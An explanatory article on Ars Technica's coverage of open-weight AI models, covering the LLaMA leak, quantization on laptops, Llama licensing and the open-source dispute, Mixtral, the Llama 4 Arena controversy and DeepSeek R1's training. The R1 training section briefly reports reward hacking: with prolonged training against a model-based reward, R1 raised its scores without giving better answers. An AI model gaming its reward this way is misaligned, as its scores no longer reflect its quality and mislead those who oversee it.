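# Ars Technica's reporting on open-weight AI models since the 2023 LLaMA leak

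## The LLaMA leak and language models on laptops, February to March 2023

Open-weight AI models are ones that people can download and run on their own computers. In early 2023, users could reach the best-known language models, including those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, only through a website or a paid service. In March 2023, copies of LLaMA, a language model from Facebook's owner Meta, spread across the internet without Meta's permission, and about a week later programmers had it running on laptops. The technology news site Ars Technica covered that development and has reported on open-weight models since.

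Ken Fisher and Jon Stokes founded Ars Technica in 1998 for computer enthusiasts, and the magazine publisher Condé Nast has owned it since May 2008. Benj Edwards was its senior AI reporter during this period, until the site dismissed him in March 2026 over a retracted article. In August 2024, Condé Nast signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI on the use of its publications' content, but neither company disclosed the terms. OpenAI sells access to models that compete with open-weight ones, so the agreement is relevant to readers of the coverage, though the owner's interest is not evidence about what its reporters wrote. This account relies on independent descriptions of the coverage and on primary documents.

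### Weights and the LLaMA models

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The calculation contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes them little by little so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The weights determine the model's output, so anyone with the weights file and a program to run it has the model.

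Meta needed about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips to train its largest LLaMA model, but copying the trained model takes only as long as a download, so it matters who can get the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run, whatever the licence allows them to do. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner, and the developer can refuse a request or cut off a user. A developer can't do either to someone running a copy on their own computer. That person can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change how it behaves.

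Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes of roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. In the claim that drew most attention, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that the 13-billion model beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, on most benchmarks. It scored 46.9% against GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 fields. It also beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests for which both models have scores. Some of the margins were thin (79.2 against 78.9 on one of those five), and GPT-3's common-sense scores came from OpenAI's earlier paper rather than a new run under the same conditions. Even so, the 13-billion model at least matched GPT-3 with about one-thirteenth as many weights.

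DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that, for a fixed training budget, a smaller model trained on more text beats a larger one trained on less. They recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model. Touvron and colleagues objected that this calculation leaves out the computation needed to run the finished model. A developer trains a model once, but every token it then produces takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, or about 26 billion for LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter model and 350 billion for GPT-3. A developer who expects heavy use should therefore keep training a small model well after a larger one would have made better use of the training budget. Meta trained its two smaller models on a trillion tokens each, and the 7-billion-parameter model was still improving when training ended.

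### The leak

Meta published the code for running the models but restricted access to these weights, saying it wanted to prevent misuse. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered them under a noncommercial research licence, with access "on a case-by-case basis" for academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society.

The restriction held for a week, until someone uploaded the weights on 3 March as a torrent, a download that users' computers share directly with one another, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan. The same day, somebody filed a proposal on Meta's code page to add the link to the official instructions. On 4 March a second proposal linked to copies on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Meta sent takedown requests for those copies on 6 March, calling them "unauthorized distribution", and Hugging Face complied. On 20 March Meta filed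 a copyright notice with the code-hosting site GitHub against a script that downloaded the weights from another server, and GitHub removed the script the next day.

None of this could affect the copies that people had already downloaded. In practice LLaMA had been an open-weight model since 3 March, though the licence still barred anyone from building a commercial product on it. In *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, published in Fortune on 8 March, Guzman (2023) reported that Meta said it would not give up open research. Guzman also described a disagreement that the leak had sharpened. Some researchers wanted outsiders to be able to examine models for flaws and biases, while others, along with some politicians, feared what bad actors would do with the same access.

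### Fitting the model into a laptop

Running a leaked model required enough memory to hold all its weights. Meta's files stored each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights needed about 14 GB. GPT-3 at the same precision would need 350 GB, or five of the larger, 80 GB A100 chips. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, put the price of one such chip at $8,000 or more.

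On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. He had already rewritten Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, for the same purpose. Llama.cpp was written in plain C and C++, relied on no other software libraries, and could run LLaMA entirely on a computer's main processor, without a graphics chip. Its stated goal was to run the model on a MacBook using 4-bit quantization.

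Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so the program has to round. In llama.cpp's simplest current 4-bit format, the program finds the weight furthest from zero in each block of 32. If that weight is −0.8, the program uses 16 levels from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, and stores only the number of the nearest level for each weight. A weight of 0.234 comes back as 0.2. The program also stores the step size for each block in 16 bits, so 32 weights take 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

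At exactly 4 bits each, 7 billion weights would take 3.5 GB, but Willison's file was about 4 GB, according to his *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp* (2023). Meta's "7B" model has 6.7 billion weights, and "4-bit" formats use more than 4 bits per weight. llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation lists 4.5 for one and 5 for another. These figures give file sizes of 3.8 GB and 4.2 GB, on either side of Willison's.

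Rounding lowers a model's quality somewhat, and the usual measure of the loss is perplexity. If a model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th token that actually occurred in a test text of *N* tokens, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in six would have a perplexity of 6. In llama.cpp's table, which the project now labels outdated, the 4.5-bit format raises the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter model from 5.91 to 6.16 (about 4%) and the 13-billion-parameter model from 5.25 to 5.39 (about 2.5%). Perplexity is an average over ordinary text, so a model could lose more on a particular skill.

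In the same table, the 13-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits takes 6.8 GB and predicts text better than the 7-billion-parameter model at full precision, which takes 13 GB. Someone short of memory is therefore better off rounding the larger model than running the smaller one at full precision. Rounding also makes a model faster, since a processor spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. On four processor threads, it cut the 7-billion-parameter model's time per token from 127 milliseconds to 55.

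The sizes below come from elsewhere in the llama.cpp documentation and the scores from the LLaMA paper, which tested the models before any quantization.

| LLaMA model | Original size | 4-bit size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 13 GB | 3.9 GB | 35.1% |
| 13 billion | 24 GB | 7.8 GB | 46.9% |
| 33 billion | 60 GB | 19.5 GB | 57.8% |
| 65 billion | 120 GB | 38.5 GB | 63.4% |

Willison ran the 7-billion-parameter model on the evening of 10 March and the 13-billion one the next morning. "I thought it would be a few more years", he wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023). The title refers to an image generator whose open release in August 2022 set off a burst of outside development. His laptop had 64 GB of memory, and GPT-3 would have needed about 88 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, so he needed Meta's smaller model as well as Gerganov's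 program.

Willison also saw risks in this. He listed spam, romance scams and automated radicalization among the likely uses, and observed that companies had lost what limited control they had over how people used their models. He also doubted that LLaMA itself had much of a future. He thought that unless Meta relaxed the licence, the model would mainly prove that consumer hardware could run such models.

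### "GPT-3-level"

Ars Technica covered the story on 13 March. Edwards wrote in his headline that readers could "now run a GPT-3-level AI model" on a laptop, a phone and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Later accounts of llama.cpp cite the article when describing the program's aim of running well without special hardware.

Willison recorded runs of LLaMA on all three kinds of device in the headline, and the laptop may have been his own. On 12 March Artem Andreenko got the 7-billion-parameter model working on a Raspberry Pi with 4 GB of memory, at about 10 seconds a token, and on 13 March Anish Thite got LLaMA working on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds a token. The word "run" in the headline was accurate, but both devices were too slow for conversation. A short paragraph of a hundred tokens would have taken about 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and 43 minutes on the phone.

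"GPT-3-level" was a fair description of what Touvron and colleagues had found for the model run on the laptop, but they tested the 13-billion-parameter model at full precision, while laptop owners were running a rounded copy. The model led GPT-3 by only three points on MMLU, so a small loss of accuracy from rounding could erase most of that lead. The description fits the Raspberry Pi less well, because its 7-billion-parameter model trailed GPT-3 by almost nine points on MMLU and scored lower on five of the seven common-sense tests, though only slightly on some of them.

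The comparison was with GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, whereas readers in 2023 would have had ChatGPT in mind. The LLaMA paper gives a score of 77.4% on MMLU for a later OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, well above anything Meta had trained. The leaked models also simply continued a text, because they had not had the fine-tuning that makes a chatbot follow instructions. A Stanford laboratory began to supply this within days with Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. Independent accounts of Edwards's article do not show whether it drew these distinctions.

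### The same laptop, later

If a GPT-3-class model on a laptop was a beginning, local models should have kept improving. Willison kept the laptop, so newer models can be tested on the same hardware, which makes this expectation easier to check than most from that month.

In December 2024 he ran Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on the laptop he had used in March 2023, and described the result in *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop* (2024). The download was 42 GB. His first attempt used up all the memory and crashed the computer, but the second worked after he closed his browser and code editor. On LiveBench, an independent set of tests, the model averaged 49.78, compared with 49.83 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 and 50.64 for the GPT-4o of that November. A model of GPT-4's class reached the laptop about 21 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023,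 compared with nearly three years for a model of GPT-3's class.

Willison himself gave two reasons for caution. LiveBench had tested the full model, while he was running a 4-bit version, which probably scores lower. Llama 3.3 also ranked first of all models at following instructions, which may have raised its average.

Willison's first models took up 4 and 8 GB, while Llama 3.3 filled most of the machine's memory. A fairer comparison is with LLaMA's 65-billion-parameter version, which at 38.5 GB would already have fitted in March 2023, as the table above shows. That model and Llama 3.3 are similar in size and differ mainly in training. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for the first and more than 15 trillion for the second. The gain came from training on more data, as the LLaMA paper had argued for, and from the fine-tuning that the original lacked.

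Small models improved too. In May 2025 Willison (2025) found that Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, could summarize short articles, write simple database queries and produce working Python from a paragraph of description. It used between 4 and 5 GB of memory, about as much as the first LLaMA file had needed. Two months later the old laptop ran a much larger Chinese model, GLM-4.5 Air. Its 106 billion weights take up 206 GB as published, but another developer had compressed them to 44 GB, at 3 bits each, to fit on 64 GB machines. *My 2.5 year old laptop can write Space Invaders in JavaScript now* (2025) reports that the model wrote a playable version of the game.

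The 2026 tests are less clear evidence, because Willison had by then bought a laptop with twice the memory. But the models had also become smaller. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) used a 17 GB file, which the 2023 laptop could easily have held. On the new laptop, the model built a small web tool from a single prompt and marked the position of pelicans in a photograph. On a separate desktop machine, it also worked as a coding agent, reading the files of a software project to answer a question about it. He judged that it would have been competitive with the best closed models of a year earlier. That is one experienced user's opinion after two days with the model, and the benchmark results available at the time were Alibaba's own.

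Phones now run language models much faster than 26 seconds a token. In April 2026 Willison described a 2.5 GB model from Google as fast and "genuinely useful" on an iPhone, in his collected notes on local models, *166 posts tagged “local-llms”*. The same notes quote Gerganov, who said in June 2026 that he had been using a 27-billion-parameter model almost daily for small maintenance jobs on his own software. He called the jobs "nothing really impressive".

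Closed models also improved over the same years, so this progress does not mean that laptop models caught up. In May 2026, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) called the models that fit on a laptop "a lot weaker than the frontier", even though they beat expectations. Willison's main complaint in his August test was speed. The 27-billion-parameter model produced 15 to 30 tokens a second, against 74 and 184 for two of OpenAI's hosted models, and newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer. At its default setting, the 27-billion-parameter model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle. With reasoning switched off, it took a little over two minutes but drew the bicycle less well.

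## Llama 2, Mistral and the dispute over the term "open source", July 2023 to December 2024

In March 2023 Willison doubted that LLaMA had much of a future unless Meta relaxed its research licence. Four months later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, under a licence that allowed businesses to build products on it. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reported that the weights were free, though Microsoft and Amazon also offered hosted versions.

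Meta and much of the press called Llama 2 open source. For software, the term means that anyone may use a program for any purpose, which Llama 2's licence did not allow.

### The Llama 2 licence

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets users run, copy, modify and redistribute the model for free. It excludes any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in June 2023, the month before the release. Such a company must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. A start-up that passed 700 million later would keep its rights, so the clause affected only companies that were already very large. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, suggested Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat as examples. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Robison that Meta seemed to want to keep big competitors from benefiting from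 its work. Meta declined to comment.

The agreement also forbids using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, unless that model derives from Llama 2. This rules out using Llama 2 to build unrelated models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An acceptable use policy bans crimes such as fraud, as well as uses in lawful fields where people could get hurt, including military work, controlled substances and the operation of critical infrastructure.

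The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the Open Source Definition, which lists the conditions a licence must meet. Point 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and point 6 against fields of endeavour. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the organization objected to the 700 million clause because it restricts some users, and to the acceptable use policy because it restricts some purposes. It did not discuss the rule on outputs, which also appears to conflict with point 6 because it limits what people may do with the model.

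The organization mainly argued that users should be able to decide how to use a technology without asking permission. It said that nobody can predict which uses will matter, and that the Linux operating system reached medical devices and rockets because its licence did not limit its use. It added that even requiring users to obey the law causes trouble when laws conflict or are unjust.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open source drives innovation because more developers can build with the technology. ZDNET's *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model* (2023) quoted the company's view that collaboration would make the models "better and safer". These are reasons to release weights, not to call a licence with such restrictions open source. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was "not a fully open source system" but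 was far more open than other recent state-of-the-art models.

Events in 2024 showed the limits of restrictions like these, which some people defend as a way to prevent misuse. Researchers at China's top military academy reportedly built a military tool on Llama, and Meta could only reply that the licence did not authorize it. In November 2024 Meta allowed the US government and its military contractors to use Llama for military purposes, but kept the ban for other countries. Meta was thus deciding who could use the model and for what, which the Open Source Initiative had objected to.

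### Ars Technica's change of wording

Ars Technica first followed Meta in calling Llama 2 open source, and the web address of Edwards's article of 18 July 2023 still contains the words "open source AI model". The site changed its description after recognizing the 700 million clause and the rule on outputs. The article's headline is "Meta launches Llama 2, a source-available AI model that allows commercial applications". The same headline, marked as updated, appears under 20 July in a list of press coverage by the Open Source Initiative (2023), which does not name the outlet. If that date is a guide, Ars made the change within two days.

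Other outlets handled the problem differently. ZDNET kept "open source" in its headline but noted that the Open Source Initiative had not approved the licence. Axios described a "customized partial open source license". Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) used the term without qualification. Ars at first made the same mistake as others, but its corrected headline was the most accurate of these.

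"Source-available" is still an awkward term for a model. It comes from software, where the source is the code that programmers write. Llama 2's closest equivalent would include its training data, which Meta did not publish. In July 2023 researchers at Radboud University ranked 20 language models by openness and placed Llama 2 above only ChatGPT. One of them, Mark Dingemanse, called Meta's use of "open source" "positively misleading", partly because the training data was undocumented. Ars also called Llama 2 "weights available", which accurately describes what Meta released, and "openly licensed", which is hardly better than the term it replaced.

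### Mixtral and its experts

On 8 December 2023 the French company Mistral posted a torrent link to a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, without any explanation. It described the model three days later, as Willison recounted at the time. Mistral released it under Apache 2.0, an established open source licence that sets no limit on a user's size and has no list of banned purposes.

Mixtral also had an unusual design. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and in most models of the time every token used all the weights in every layer. Most of a layer's weights are in its feedforward block. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) describes a model with eight such blocks, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. A small component called a router picks two of the eight for each token.

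The router gives every expert a score, keeps the two highest and turns them into shares that add up to one. If *x* is the token's current representation, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *G*(*x*)ᵢ is that expert's share, the output is

*y* = Σ *G*(*x*)ᵢ · *E*ᵢ(*x*), with *G*(*x*) = Softmax(Top2(*x* · *W*)),

where *W* stands for the router's own weights. With top scores of 2 and 1, for example, the two shares would be 0.73 and 0.27. The other six experts have a share of zero, so the program can skip them.

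Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters, rather than the 56 billion its name implies (8 × 7), because its experts share the rest of the model. Each of the 32 layers has eight experts, and each expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 weights, or about 176 million weights. The experts total 45.1 billion parameters, and the shared parts add about 1.6 billion. Each token uses two experts per layer, or 11.3 billion weights, plus the shared 1.6 billion, which gives the paper's figure of 13 billion "active" parameters.

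Computation depends on the number of active parameters, at roughly two operations for each, but memory depends on the total, because the router chooses experts again for every token at every layer and may choose any of them. In the middle layer that Jiang and colleagues examined, the router's first choice stayed the same from one token to the next only about a quarter of the time. Users also couldn't save memory by deleting the experts for a subject such as biology, because the researchers found no clear division by topic. Biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to the experts in similar proportions.

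| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Memory at 16 bits | Operations per token | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 13 billion | 26 GB | 26 billion | 55.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 93 GB | 26 billion | 70.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 140 GB | 140 billion | 69.9% |

Mixtral therefore needed two-thirds of the memory of the largest Llama 2 but less than a fifth of the computation. At 4.5 bits per weight, it would take about 26 GB, which fits in the memory of a 64 GB laptop. It should run on that laptop at roughly the speed of a 13-billion-parameter model, because the processor fetches only the chosen experts. Jiang and colleagues warn, however, that routing adds some overhead.

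Mixtral scored about the same on MMLU as Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 (70.0%), the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT. It was well ahead of Llama 2 70B in mathematics (28.4% against 13.8% on competition problems) and programming (40.2% against 29.3% on one test), but not in reading comprehension. Mistral itself ran the comparison with Llama, using the same procedure for both companies' models. Independent accounts do not show how Ars Technica covered the release.

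Mixtral's licence had none of the restrictions that had caused the argument over Llama 2, but the Mixtral paper contains almost no information about the training data except that it was multilingual. Mistral also kept a stronger model, Mistral-medium, closed.

### Llama 3 and Llama 3.1

Meta continued to improve its models mainly through more training. Llama 3, released on 18 April 2024 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. For the smaller model, that was 75 times the amount recommended under DeepMind's 2022 calculation, and its performance was still improving. Zuckerberg said the smaller model was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2.

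Llama 3.1 followed on 23 July, and its largest version had 405 billion parameters. Meta called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model". Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, agreed that its benchmark results were competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Few people could run the 405B model themselves, because it needed about 810 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight and about 228 GB even at 4.5 bits.

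Meta recommended Llama 3.1 405B for distillation and for generating training data, and changed the licence to allow both, according to Data Phoenix's *Meta wants the open source Llama 3.1 405B to compete with heavyweights*. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* both kept the limit of 700 million users, counted in the month before each new release. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has no such limit.

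Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* explained the strategy as an attempt to shape the industry in Meta's favour, since Meta, unlike OpenAI and Google, did not sell AI subscriptions. Zuckerberg, quoted in Willison (2024), predicted that after Llama 3.1 most developers would begin "to primarily use open source". Meta's Llama releases ended less than a year later, with Llama 4 in April 2025. In April 2026 the company replaced Llama in its chatbots with a new model, Muse Spark.

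### A definition of open source AI

The Open Source Definition was written for software and does not specify what a developer must publish along with a model's weights. The Open Source Initiative spent about a year drafting a separate definition for AI. Edwards reported on the draft in an August 2024 article, "Debate over 'open source AI' term brings new push to formalize definition".

Willison linked to the article on 27 August and summarised the draft's requirements. People must be free to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. The developer must release the code and the weights under an approved licence. The developer does not have to release the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to recreate "a substantially equivalent system". Willison's post is mostly about the draft, so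 it shows that Ars covered the debate but not how Edwards treated the training-data exemption.

Willison found the exemption disappointing at first but defended it as pragmatic. The best open-weight models had all been trained on web pages or other material that their developers did not own, and no model trained entirely on openly licensed data came near them. A definition that required developers to release their training data would therefore exclude every popular model. He also valued the term "open source" mainly as a way to know what he was allowed to do with a piece of software, and he did not need the training data to know that.

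The objection is that people cannot fully study a model without seeing what it learned from. The Open Source Initiative partly conceded this in its notes on the draft, which describe training data as valuable for understanding a model's biases. It replied that developers do not need the data to modify a finished model, and that copyright and privacy laws often prevent them from sharing it. The reply is convincing for modification, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune them, but weaker for study. After Meta released Llama 4, for example, some users accused it of having trained the model on benchmark questions. Meta denied this, and outsiders could not check the denial against the training data.

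The Open Source Initiative published the final definition in October 2024. It requires details about training data that Meta does not disclose for Llama, and a Meta spokesperson said the company disagreed with the definition. Mixtral would probably also fail to meet it, despite its licence, because Mistral has revealed little about its data.

The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* argued that the new definition wasn't needed to judge the Llama 3 licences, because they still broke points 5 and 6 of the older Open Source Definition. It added that newer versions also excluded people in the European Union. The Free Software Foundation reached a similar conclusion about the Llama 3.1 licence in January 2025.

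### Edwards, benchmarks and Chatbot Arena

If developers release models faster than anyone can study them, reporters need another way to judge claims such as "frontier-level". On the day of the Llama 3.1 release, Willison quoted Edwards as writing that benchmarks "aren't necessarily scientifically sound" and do not convey what using a model is like. Edwards called leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena "a better way to judge new LLMs". The date suggests that the passage comes from an article on Llama 3.1, but Willison credits only Edwards and gives no title.

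Chatbot Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. A model rated *R*₁ should beat one rated *R*₂ in a fraction 1/(1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)) of votes. In December 2023, Mixtral had a rating of 1121, so it should have won 50.6% of votes against the best GPT-3.5 version, rated 1117, and 33% against GPT-4 Turbo, rated 1243.

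Edwards had reason to like this method, because visitors ask their own questions and a developer cannot simply train a model on the answers. The votes also measure something closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice exam does. In March 2024 he had written an article about Anthropic's Claude 3 overtaking GPT-4 in the Arena for the first time.

Llama 4 exposed a weakness in the method. On 5 April 2025, Meta released two mixture-of-experts models like Mixtral. The larger one, Maverick, had 400 billion parameters and used 17 billion of them for each token. Meta's announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, gave an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". On the 17 April leaderboard, only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 1417. But people could not download the version that Meta had tested. The released model came 32nd when the Arena tested it, as The Decoder's *Meta's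 Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported.

The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the customization clearer, and they changed their rules. They also published more than 2,000 comparisons, in which the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules had not expressly forbidden customized models and that the model's leaderboard name included the word "Experimental". Zuckerberg later said on a podcast, quoted by Willison, that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could reach the top.

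Meta had also tested 27 private versions on the Arena before the release. Willison explained that a company that tests many versions can publish only the best score. Chance alone would raise that score. Suppose that all 27 versions were equally good and that each rating had a margin of error of about 11 or 12 points, as a new Google model's had that month after some 3,300 votes. The highest rating would then be about 12 points too high on average. That is far too little to explain a fall from near the top to 32nd place, so most of the gap must have come from real differences in how the two versions wrote.

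The released model looked less impressive on conventional benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was then tracking, on an index that combines many tests. The episode weakens Edwards's claim that voting is the better method, but it does not show that voting is useless, because the Arena also placed the model well below the top once it tested the right version. Voters' tastes also gave companies something to optimize for, and Meta did so easily. Ars Technica itself later covered criticism of the leaderboard in *New study accuses LM Arena of gaming its popular AI benchmark*, and warned in the subheading that the "popular AI vibe test may not be as fair as it seems".

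## DeepSeek R1 and the coverage since January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released the open-weight model R1 on 20 January 2025, less than three months before Meta released Llama 4. R1 matched one of the best closed models on several tests. Its MIT licence allows any use as long as copies keep the copyright notice. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. OpenAI had offered a closed reasoning model, o1, since autumn 2024.

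By 27 January, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell about 17% that day, a loss of about $593 billion in market value. News reports had said that R1 performed as well as o1 and had cost less than $6 million. R1 did roughly match o1 in mathematics and programming, but the cost figure mostly concerned a different model.

### The large model and the small ones

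R1 is a mixture of experts, like Mixtral. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it needs about half as much computation per token as Llama 2 70B. It needs much more memory, however. Even at 4.5 bits per weight, R1 would take about 377 GB, almost six times the memory of the laptop on which Willison first ran LLaMA.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models that fit on ordinary hardware. Four are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two are versions of Llama, with 8 and 70 billion. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made them by distillation, fine-tuning the existing models on about 800,000 examples it had collected while training R1. Most of the examples were worked solutions that an intermediate version of R1 had written and a check had found correct. The 32-billion-parameter version,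 which takes about 18 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter, is therefore Qwen with extra training rather than R1 itself. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that this version still beat OpenAI's o1-mini in DeepSeek's tests of competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

Having the weights also let people run R1 on their own computers, without sending data to DeepSeek. On 30 January, Italy ordered the company to block its chatbot over its privacy policy, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February. DeepSeek's service also deleted some answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre after the model had written them. The downloaded model doesn't have that filter, but it still sometimes repeats the Chinese government's positions.

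### Learning from a group of answers

DeepSeek first built an experimental version called R1-Zero from V3-Base, a model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It gave R1-Zero no worked solutions to imitate. The model attempted problems with checkable answers, and a program scored each attempt by comparing the final answer with the correct one in mathematics and running the code against tests in programming. A second score rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

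The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares the model's attempts at the same problem with one another. If *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

If the model gives four answers and only the first and last are right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

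DeepSeek used 16 answers per question. If only one is right, it has an advantage of about +3.9 and the others have −0.26 each, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large effect. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the comparison doesn't change the model. To keep training stable, the method stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion. It also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

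An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. The newer method uses the group's average instead. In a test on a smaller DeepSeek model, the older method did much worse than the newer one at a common default setting but came close after careful tuning, so the newer method's main benefit was needing less memory, computation and tuning.

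R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek said the model had developed ways of reasoning by itself. But the company also acknowledged that V3-Base had already been trained on web pages containing a lot of mathematical reasoning, including answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's training may therefore have strengthened habits that the base model already had, rather than created them.

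R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several further stages. It fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of readable examples that people had helped to write and check, then repeated the group training with an added reward for staying in one language. It then fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples and ran a final round of training that also covered helpfulness and safety. In that round, DeepSeek used another model's judgement as a reward for only 400 steps, because with more steps the model began to earn higher scores without giving better answers.

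These stages raised the AIME score only about two points above R1-Zero's, to 79.8%, but they raised the instruction-following score from 46.6% to 83.3%. The common description of R1 as a model that learned to reason without human examples fits R1-Zero better than R1, the model most people used.

### R1 against o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. Scores for both models exist for ten tests.

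| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
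| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Little-known facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

Each model leads on five tests, but R1's leads are smaller. The AIME had 30 questions that year, so a difference of 0.6 points is less than a fifth of a question. o1 was clearly ahead at recalling facts and editing code. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's published results because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. It had removed from its training data passages that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions, but conceded that this would miss paraphrases.

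Evaluators outside DeepSeek also rated R1 highly. On 24 January, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in the Chatbot Arena ranking that adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. The newsletter Understanding AI tested R1 alongside o1 and a Google model and called it "very impressive", given that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, about one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price. The available independent accounts do not show how Ars Technica covered R1 or whether it ran its own tests.

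### The $6 million figure

DeepSeek had not published a training cost for R1 when the $6 million figure spread. Scientific American's *Why DeepSeek’s AI Model Just Became the Top-Rated App in the U.S.* reported in January 2025 that the company had made its new model for less than that. The article compared this with the more than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given as the cost of GPT-4. It also quoted Ashlesha Nesarikar, the head of another AI company, who cautioned that the $6 million figure did not necessarily reflect the cost of building such a model from scratch.

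The figure came from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the model on which R1 was built. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.58 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. R1's own cost appeared only in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. CTV News described that number as the company's first estimate of R1's cost.

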